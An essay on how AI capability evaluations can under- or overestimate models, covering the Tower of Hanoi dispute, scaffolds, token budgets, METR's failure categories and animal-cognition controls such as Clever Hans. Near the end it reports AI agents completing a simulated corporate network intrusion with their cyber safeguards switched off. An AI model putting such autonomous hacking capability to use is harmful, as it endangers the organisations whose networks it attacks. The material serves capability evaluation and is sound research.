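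As of 2026, developers train models to reason in writing before they answer, so a test that demands an immediate answer may underestimate what an ordinary user can get from the model. But when Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested models on nine kinds of puzzle, they found that writing more did not reliably make the answers more accurate (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026).

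### Interference inside the model

A model can also contain a working method that another part of the model disrupts. The clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. In 2022 Nanda and colleagues tracked such a network during training. It memorised the practice problems and also developed a general method for solving new ones. But the memorised answers interfered with the general method even after it had formed, and the network did badly on new problems until further training removed the memorised answers.

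During that period the network had the solution but failed the test. The researchers knew this only because they had examined its internal workings, and a tester who saw only its answers could not have known. This shows that interference can happen, but not how often it explains the failures of large commercial models, which are far harder to examine.

Some recent models still make a mistake that looks similar. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that depend on a trick with questions that sound like riddles but have a straightforward answer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8% of the real riddles correctly but only 30.1% of the straightforward questions. On most of the straightforward questions, both it and GPT-5.4 looked for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only 3.4% of them, so not every recent model has this weakness.

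Whether riddle-like wording is an unfair obstacle depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to measure how flexibly a model reasons, noticing that there is no trick is part of the ability. But if a tester only wants to find out whether the model knows something, the wording could produce a false negative.

### The dispute over letter-string analogies

It is sometimes unclear whether a demand of the task is separate from the ability being tested. In a letter-string analogy, the subject sees that ABC changes to ABE and has to change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on problems like this.

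Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suspected that the models were relying on familiarity with the alphabet, so they shuffled it. "The next letter" now depended on the new order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Someone who has understood the rule "move the last letter two places along" should be able to apply it to any order.

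Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also tests counting. To find the letter two places along in an unfamiliar order, a model has to work out positions in a list, which models of the time did poorly unless they could run a program. On this view, the models may have understood the analogy but failed at counting. People have to track positions too, but as Millière and Rathkopf point out, they can look back at the shuffled alphabet and count along it, so this may be easier for them.

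Shuffling the alphabet was a sensible way to check for mere familiarity, but it also added a demand that may be harder for models than for people. A tester can check for this with an easy control task of the kind used with animals. For example, the tester can show the model the shuffled alphabet and ask which letter comes two places after M, which tests counting without the analogy. If the model fails, its failure on the analogy tells us little about its ability to reason by analogy. If it passes but still fails the analogy, trouble with counting is unlikely to explain the failure.

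The dispute concerned models from 2023 and 2024, so we can't infer from it whether models of 2026 need help with the counting. Even for the older models, the weakness mattered only if they had to work without tools.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Eight disks need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023, and 20 need more than a million.

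In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test models trained to reason in writing. They asked for a complete list of moves, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the number grew. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limits on how models reason.

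The paper attracted wide attention. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the result as strong evidence against the approach behind language models, but acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the test for the models' failures. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long, so Lawsen argued that the models knew the method but did not write out every move. Lawsen also found an error in the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models lost marks for failing to solve it.

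Other researchers then tried to find out which objections held. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that split the Hanoi puzzle into single moves. Together with the checks in the revised Apple paper, this work amounts to an informal systematic variation:

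| Suspected obstacle | Change or check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer exceeds the output limit | Shojaee and colleagues located the first wrong move | With ten disks, it usually came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves |
| Randomness in choosing tokens causes slips | Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always pick the likeliest token | It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine |
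| The model doesn't know the method | Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt | No real improvement |
| The model has to give the whole list at once | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time | Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at about eight disks |
| The model has to list moves instead of giving a method | Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves | Very high accuracy with 15 disks, in a small number of trials |
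| Small errors add up over a long run | Meyerson and colleagues used separate model calls for each move and took a vote | 20 disks solved without an error |
| Some River Crossing puzzles are impossible | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs |

The output limit does not explain the Hanoi failures. Lawsen estimated that a model with room for 64,000 tokens could list the moves for 12 disks, but conceded that accuracy collapsed well before that point. Lawsen suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. This may be true of some answers, but it doesn't explain why a model would make an illegal move halfway through a list.

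The River Crossing result changed more. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles but pointed out that the models they tested had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that needs only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the small puzzles easily, so not all reasoning models of 2025 shared this early failure. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

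The remaining weakness is in carrying out a long series of steps without a mistake. We would expect this weakness to make scores collapse suddenly as puzzles get larger. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of moves, which falls from about 73% with five disks to 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine.

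An abrupt collapse in performance as puzzles grow is weak evidence about how a model reasons. Utsho and colleagues propose that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests the model is matching familiar patterns. But by the same multiplication, which appears in their paper, a small, steady rate of error would also produce an abrupt collapse. A steady rate probably isn't the full explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

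Meyerson and colleagues' system is designed to keep errors from accumulating. Each model call handles one move and receives only the information needed for it. The system discards answers that show signs of confusion, such as a faulty format, counts each remaining answer as a vote, and keeps asking until one move leads every other by a set number of votes. If each call is right 99% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in 100 million. Fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough. However, the researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the system showed that models can carry out a plan reliably but didn't test whether they can devise one.

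Lawsen's program has a similar limitation. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues note that its solution is probably in the models' training data, so a model that writes the program may be recalling it. They compare a ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students have to work by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see what the students understand.

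That is a fair reason to ask for a list of moves if the test is about unaided, step-by-step work, but not if it is about whether someone could use the model to get the puzzle solved. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities usually wants to know the latter, since a person misusing a model can let it write a program.

The weakness persisted in 2026. That April, Utsho and colleagues tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, and reported abrupt drops in accuracy across the puzzles. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the study does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on the same puzzles.

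### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Question sets on biology, chemistry and security use the two formats that Hu and Frank compared, multiple choice and free response. AISI relies more on free response. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain that this format is closer to how people use chatbots. Someone asking a chatbot how to grow a virus, for example, has no list of options to give it. They also explain that a model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong ones.

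Guessing inflates multiple-choice scores further. A model that knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses at the rest will score about 55%. Testers can correct for pure guessing, but it is much harder to correct for a model that can rule out two options and guesses between the other two.

A list of options can also lower a score. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues (2024) in which models did better when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from a list. The wrong options in that study were written to be tempting, which may explain the difference. So a list's effect on the score depends on who wrote the wrong answers and how hard they tried to mislead.

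Written answers can hide knowledge in other ways. If the marking scheme requires two examples but the question doesn't ask for two, a model that gives one good example unfairly loses marks. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen revise each question together with its marking scheme, usually two or three times, and allow marks for partly correct answers. They also calculate the share of correct answers both among all questions and among those the model attempted, so that a refusal, or a remark that it is only a language model, isn't mistaken for ignorance.

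The marker, usually another language model, can be wrong as well. AISI measures how well its marks agree with those of human experts. The finished question sets typically reach 0.75 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement, but an unusual correct answer could still lose marks. AISI also asks each question several times, usually five, and averages the marks. For some dangers, the best of the five answers may be more relevant than the average, if the person asking could recognise it.

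Little is known about how much the format changes scores in these three subjects. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, writing before February 2025, give reasons for their choice but no scores for the same questions in both formats. Their reasons suggest that multiple-choice tests more often overestimate what a model knows, but West and colleagues' result shows that they don't always. Until someone gives the same biology or security questions to current models in both formats, nobody can convert a score from one format into the other. If a model scores 80% on a multiple-choice biology test and its successor scores 60% on an open-ended one, the successor may still know more biology.

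## How much do tools, interfaces and budgets change an AI agent's results?

A model that works as an agent can fail for reasons that don't arise when it answers a single question. Its commands may be awkward to use, the software around it may lose part of the record, or it may run out of tokens. Software and hacking exercises are good for studying these factors because a computer can check whether a program works or whether the model has found the flag.

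### How a scaffold works

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The scaffold does this for it in a loop. It sends the model the instructions, the task and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the record back. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens, money or time.

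A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long task produces more text than that, so whoever builds the scaffold has to decide how to handle the excess. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shortened every output except the last five to a single line. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) had the model summarise its earlier steps whenever the record of the task passed 130,000 tokens. If a summary leaves out something the model needs later, the attempt may fail even though the model understood the task.

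The builder also decides what happens when the model writes a command in the wrong format. The scaffold can end the attempt, or it can return an explanation of the error and prompt the model again, as Yang and colleagues' scaffold did. Ending the attempt would have tested how well the model follows a format as well as how well it programs.

### Interfaces made for people

Programmers rarely work with a bare command line; they use editors that colour the code, point out errors and jump to the right file. Yang and colleagues tested whether a model would also do better with software that suited it. They mainly used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and took their tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in popular Python packages. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds only if the code then passes all the tests for that problem.

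The ordinary Linux command line was awkward for the model because it has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and an invalid edit may produce no warning. The researchers built a small set of commands for finding, viewing and editing files. Their editor showed the changed lines after each edit and rejected edits that broke the rules of the programming language. The viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time. A person can skip irrelevant text on a screen, but a model has to process all the text it receives, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse.

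On 300 of the tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with the purpose-built interface and 11.0% with the command line. Yang and colleagues also report a gain of 10.7 percentage points, but there they compare their full system with a command-line agent that had not seen a worked demonstration. Without a demonstration, the two agents solved 16.3% and 7.3%. The demonstration helped the command-line agent more, perhaps because its interface was harder to work out.

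The researchers also changed parts of the interface one at a time, much as Bitterman recommended for animals:

| Version of the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No demonstration | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Full record kept instead of shortened | 15.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
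| No special editor | 10.3% |

The version that showed search results one at a time copied how people search in ordinary code editors. A person stops on finding the right place, but the model tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or filled its context window. It did worse with this tool than with no search tool. The gap is only 11 tasks out of 300, so chance may account for some of it, but the wasted steps are a plausible explanation.

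Giving a model an editor that rejects faulty code is a problem only if the test is meant to measure unaided work, even if the editor does part of the model's job. The same is true of letting a model write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Human programmers have the same kind of help, and so would anyone who used a model to attack a computer system.

The researchers had designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo, but it also worked for Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, which solved 13.0% of the same tasks with it. Claude had no command-line score for comparison, so it is unknown whether the interface improved its results. Both models are now several generations old, and the percentages don't indicate what current models can do, but they do show that testers could have underestimated a model by giving it the standard tools.

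### Spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs

An evaluator who reads failed attempts has to decide which failures to fix. Under METR's example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, the evaluator has more work to do if another team could quickly and predictably get better results on the same tasks. METR's companion guidelines, written when GPT-4 was the obvious model for comparison, sort failures into three kinds. As at AISI, evaluators improve the agent on practice tasks and keep other tasks for the final test.

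| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to the ability, with an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | The scaffold accidentally cuts off part of the instructions | Repairs it even during the final test, by rerunning the task, continuing from the fault or counting the attempt as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix, and no certainty that more elicitation would help | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries hard to improve it on the practice tasks, but leaves any failures on the final test |
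| Trade-off: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may cause trouble on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either repairs it like a spurious failure, or works on it in practice and accepts what remains |

Under this scheme, a refusal counts as a spurious failure, and so does a model's habit of stopping early and suggesting that someone else finish the job. According to METR, one sign of a spurious failure is that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. Another is that it happens repeatedly in the same direction. A model that always underestimates a task's difficulty may need only a line of advice, but one that sometimes overestimates it and sometimes underestimates it probably has poor judgement.

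METR also lists ways in which a task can accidentally be harder for an agent than for a person. A website may block the agent because its behaviour looks automated. A task may depend on reacting in time, while the agent has to wait in a queue for the model to become available. People may also have relied, without noticing, on information that the agent can't access.

Some obstacles come from the method an agent chooses. It may do arithmetic directly instead of writing a short program, or click through a graphical interface instead of typing a command. METR describes these as approaches that suit people better than agents, and usually treats them as trade-offs. Telling an agent to always write a program would help with long sums but could waste effort elsewhere.

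The scheme is cautious and may overstate an agent's ability. If the evaluator counts an attempt as a success because a fault interrupted it, the agent might still have failed at a later step. The scheme also depends on judgement, and a developer that wanted a low score could call an inconvenient failure real. METR therefore asks for each failure to be explained in writing, so that an outsider can check the explanation against the record. It treats a score that falls after reruns as a sign of manipulation.

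METR called its recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation by these rules or tested whether the three kinds of failure are distinct in practice. Later experiments have examined one commonly suspected cause of failure, a budget that is too small, but not the whole scheme. METR's protocol gives an agent a budget of at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. For an eight-hour job at an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600 of computation per attempt.

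### The five- to twentyfold estimate

Elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power, according to an estimate in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The institute credits the estimate only to "research", but the figure closely matches the main result of *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). That paper reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and further training on special data.

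These techniques had been tested on different tasks, so their gains were hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics test may be a much larger or smaller improvement than ten points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 50%, and a new tool raises its score to 60%. If a model without the tool would need compute *C′* to score 60%, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much as multiplying the training compute by five.

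Toolformer, a 2023 model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, illustrates the method. Its developers trained it to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat the much larger GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the gain above 20 for those tasks. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but its translation did not noticeably improve, so the gain there was 1, which means no gain.

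Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Most of these figures are minimum estimates, because the researchers knew only that a small model with the technique had beaten a larger one without it. The institute's phrase "between five and twenty times" wrongly suggests an upper limit. One system that used a web browser and chose the best of several answers had a gain above 220 on a test of truthfulness.

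Some of the figures may also be too high. Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on other researchers' published results, and those researchers may have chosen tests that favored their methods. In some comparisons, the developers had trained the larger model poorly for its size, which made the technique look better. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models, it was smaller. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that particular test. For one mathematics technique, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which can't be taken literally.

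The estimate has two further problems when evaluators apply it to dangerous-capability tests. Several of the techniques involve more training, in one case using about 10% as much compute as the original training, and this extra training may have created new abilities. The method also works badly for agents. A model with no scaffold cannot browse the web or run a program, however much training it has had, so evaluators have no unscaffolded result to compare with the agent's. The review includes one rough figure for an agent, a gain above 10 on programming problems, but that agent used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

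The review supports Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that a measured capability is a minimum that later techniques may raise, but nobody can find a 2026 agent's true ability by multiplying its score by five or twenty. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers act before a model reaches a dangerous level, to allow for improvements that evaluators haven't found.

### Experiments with budgets and scaffolds

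Evaluators can study the effect of a token budget by running the model again with a higher limit, or by working out how many completed attempts would have succeeded under a lower one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of hacking and cyber defence, recommends the second method because it uses the same attempts for both limits, so luck does not affect the comparison. But a model that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked differently, and the method cannot show what would happen above the original limit.

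In the largest of these studies, McFadyen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets about ten to a thousand times higher than usual. Published tests with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question. McFadyen and colleagues allowed five million, and they allowed 50 million or 100 million for the hacking exercises.

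*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) examines whether token limits caused the failures of two unnamed models on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares its own scaffold for finding and confirming security flaws with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The main results of the four studies are these:

| Source | What changed | Result |
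|---|---|---|
| McFadyen and colleagues | Much larger budgets, with the same scaffold for all models in the main experiment | Substantial gains in hacking, hard mathematics, expert questions and command-line tasks; weaker gains on some other benchmarks |
| *Beyond Success Rate* | More spending per task | More successes on Cybench; no meaningful gain on a defensive exercise |
| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* | 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Almost no extra successes |
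| *AgentXploit* | Four times the usual tokens for Codex | 38.4% rose to 45.8% |
| *AgentXploit* | Specialised scaffold instead of Codex, with the same token limit | 59.3% against 46.3% |

The last row suggests that a good scaffold can matter more than a larger budget. But the two systems may not have used the same model, so we can't be confident that the scaffold caused the 13-point difference.

Running out of tokens does not prove that a model needed more of them. One of the unnamed models reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but its success rate hardly rose as the budget grew. It seems to have used the tokens without getting closer to a solution.

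A better check is to plot the success rate against the number of tokens used. If the line is still rising at the token limit, the result probably understates the model's ability. If the line is flat, more tokens alone may not help, although a different scaffold might. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat line can also result from a limit on the number of steps, a timeout or poor handling of the record.

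The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in one attempt. The system showed the model whether each answer was correct in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, and correctness feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a set of software tasks.

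Whether this feedback is fair depends on the danger being tested. An attacker usually finds out whether an attempted break-in worked, so a hacking test can reasonably provide that information. But a person who asks a chatbot a difficult biology question often can't tell whether the answer is right, so a score that allows many guesses with feedback would exaggerate how much the model helps.

Evaluators can also divide a budget among several separate attempts. This worked best on benchmarks of written questions, where starting over loses little, and worst on tasks where the model had to build up a working state on a computer, because each new attempt lost the earlier progress.

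### Do newer models need less help?

By contrast, the evidence suggests that newer models gain more from large token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same scaffold, prompts and budgets. With a large budget, the newer models usually solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A test with a small, fixed budget can therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones, making progress look slower than it is.

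This may explain why extra tokens made little difference on Cybench in the January 2026 study of the unnamed models but helped in the July study, *Beyond Success Rate*. The two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

There is little evidence on scaffolds. McFadyen and colleagues used the same scaffold for every model in their main comparison, so we cannot tell from their results whether newer models depend on it less. They did get large gains with a fairly simple scaffold. Davidson and colleagues, however, found that larger models often benefited more from added techniques, and that small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use tools at all.

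*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that special interfaces for agents are a temporary fix, and that developers should redesign software so that machines can use it directly. Agents would then need fewer special interfaces even if the models stayed the same. Finding out whether newer models depend less on scaffolds would require an experiment that tests an old and a new model, each with both a plain and an elaborate scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same number of tokens. If the elaborate scaffold helped the new model less than the old one, and the new model was not already near a perfect score, that would be good evidence that scaffolds matter less than they did.

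### The Zero Energy results

The December 2026 results on Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, show how conditions can make the same test easier in some ways and harder in others. In April 2026, the institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

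GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and an unrelated technical fault ended the other early. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These sums are small by METR's standard. At $100 an hour, the budget under METR's rule would be $4,000 for a 20-hour task like The Last Ones.

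AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user of the public versions could do. Other conditions made the exercise easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automatic security controls but no team watching for and responding to intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details but began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

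Some conditions may have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, and the network lacked the cloud services and real users that can give an attacker other ways in. The network was smaller than most company networks, so there were fewer possible routes but also less to search.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. That is reasonable for moving through a well-protected network from a foothold, which both models did repeatedly. The results do not establish a minimum for breaking in from outside, because the configuration error had already given the models part of that access. They also do not show whether the models could have avoided detection by an active security team. AISI plans separate starting points outside and inside the network in the next version of the range.

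The models also built or repaired their own tools and ran experiments to test their ideas, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This is weak evidence that the newest models depend less on the tools a scaffold provides, since they may be able to build a tool the evaluator left out.

The Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so the task was possible, unlike some of the River Crossing puzzles. But according to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Running Sol again with a much larger budget would show whether the original budget was too small.

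## When do tests make a model look more capable than it is?

A subject can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists learned to check for this after a horse convinced a panel of experts that he could do arithmetic. Language models can also pass without the ability, though in different ways. Even a fairly earned score may be a poor guide to what people could do with the model.

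### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German horse named Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed to add, divide, tell the time, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. A commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none. Hans could perform even when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals.

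The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle in 1907. Most of his experiments compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013). In one version, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Neither man knew the other's number, so neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, according to Pfungst's account as quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020). Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* reports more generally that Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and the horse could see him, and 6% of the time when von Osten did not know it.

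Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that Hans kept tapping until he noticed a slight, involuntary change in the person watching him. Hans still read these signals even when Pfungst tried to suppress them in himself.

Sending the owner away was a poor control, because anyone who knew the answer gave the same cues. Hiding the answer from the questioner was a good control because it removed the suspected cue without changing the horse, the sums or the tapping, so a horse that could add should have done just as well.

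A control condition rules out only the explanations that someone has thought of. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example from research on infants in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants usually reached for the helper. The researchers had checked several other explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scenes only. When they moved the bouncing to the hindering scenes, the infants preferred the hinderer. The first group replied in 2015 that the new scenes had hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

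### Five principles from animal research

In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue that people who test language models should adopt habits that animal researchers developed after cases like Hans's. They propose five principles.

One precaution is to design control conditions as if trying to prove one's own explanation wrong. In a 1967 study, chimpanzees saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick the same picture from several. They were right more than 90% of the time and seemed to have grasped the idea of matching. Further tests showed that they had instead memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation.

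The second is to vary the materials. In 2000 Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace tested whether macaques could judge the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover more area, so a monkey could succeed by comparing areas. The researchers therefore kept the total area constant, but this made the shapes in larger groups smaller, so a monkey could go by size instead. To prevent this, they also varied the size of the shapes irregularly. In all they used seven sets of pictures, each designed to block a different way of succeeding without judging number. The number of pictures matters too. In a 2008 study of matching, pigeons memorised the answers when there were only 24 pictures and switched to a general rule when there were 768.

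The third principle is to study how a subject fails, because a total score doesn't show the pattern of its errors. The fourth is to separate claims about behaviour from claims about what produces it. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey to practise on, and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers call this "functional" teaching because it has the effect of teaching, whether or not the adults have any idea what the pups know. The fifth is to suit the test to the subject, as a species-fair comparison requires. The first two principles mainly prevent false positives, while the fifth prevents false negatives, so a tester who applies only some of them will err in one direction.

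### Morgan's Canon and its critics

Under the third principle, Rane and colleagues recommend Morgan's Canon, a 19th-century rule from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. In Hans's case, it favours the explanation that he was reading faces over the explanation that he was doing arithmetic.

Many philosophers reject the rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of their objections. It is often unclear which of two faculties is lower. There are also several kinds of simplicity, which can favour opposite conclusions. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call point out that a learned rule of behaviour can explain each experiment on what chimpanzees know about others' minds, but every new result then needs a new rule. A single richer ability may be the simpler explanation overall. Some scholars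 add that Morgan argued from evolution rather than simplicity, reasoning that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and should therefore be rarer.

That evolutionary reason does not apply to language models, which have no such ancestry. It also isn't obvious that memory is a "lower" faculty for a system trained on a large part of the internet. The rule is a risky default in dangerous-capability evaluations, because testers who always prefer the explanation that credits the model with less will make more false negatives. Pfungst didn't need the rule, because his two explanations predicted different results and he ran an experiment that could tell them apart.

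### GPT-4o and the ranking task

Rane and colleagues tried out their principles by testing OpenAI's GPT-4o on transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". Many animals can do something like it, including rats, pigeons and monkeys.

In the first experiment, the prompt compared neighbouring items in a series of seven, with statements such as "A is bigger than B", and the model then had to compare two of the items. The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of characters. The reverse order contradicted what the model had learned about animals.

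The second experiment copied a procedure for animals. The researchers chose seven unrelated words and gave them a secret ranking. In each trial the model saw two neighbouring words from the ranking, picked one and learned whether it was correct. It got each of the six pairs right within three to five trials, and the researchers gave it ten trials of each. Then they tested pairs that it had never seen together, such as the second word and the sixth. They left out the first and last words because the first had always been correct and the last always wrong, so the model could have chosen well by remembering which words usually won. The version of *Position* submitted for review gives these results:

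| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple questions with a few items | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reversed order | 78% |
| Seven words, learned trial by trial | 40% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the last result is roughly chance. The review version's description of this test is inconsistent. It excludes the words at the ends of the ranking but reports results for words up to six places apart, and in a list of seven only the two end words are that far apart.

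Rane and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences, and that its high scores depended on the wording and the items. But the model was right 92% of the time on random strings, where it could not have known beforehand which string was "bigger". Knowledge about animals therefore explains little of its success, which counts against the strongest form of their claim.

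The lower score with reversed animals is also weak evidence of a missing ability, since people can make transitive inferences and still show a similar weakness. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave people eight statements that ranked nine animals by weight, in shuffled order, and told them to answer from the statements alone. When the animals were neighbours in the ranking, people were right 95% of the time if the answer agreed with real life and 76% if it did not. When the animals were further apart, accuracy was 83% to 87% if the answer agreed with real life and 56% to 61% if it did not.

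### Was the trial-by-trial test fair?

The trial-by-trial task still used words, but the model was no longer told that they had an order. Without that information, the unseen pairs have no certain answer. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock does not beat paper. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point about their own version of the task in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. In their view, a learner's answers to the unseen pairs show what it tends to assume rather than measuring capability as such.

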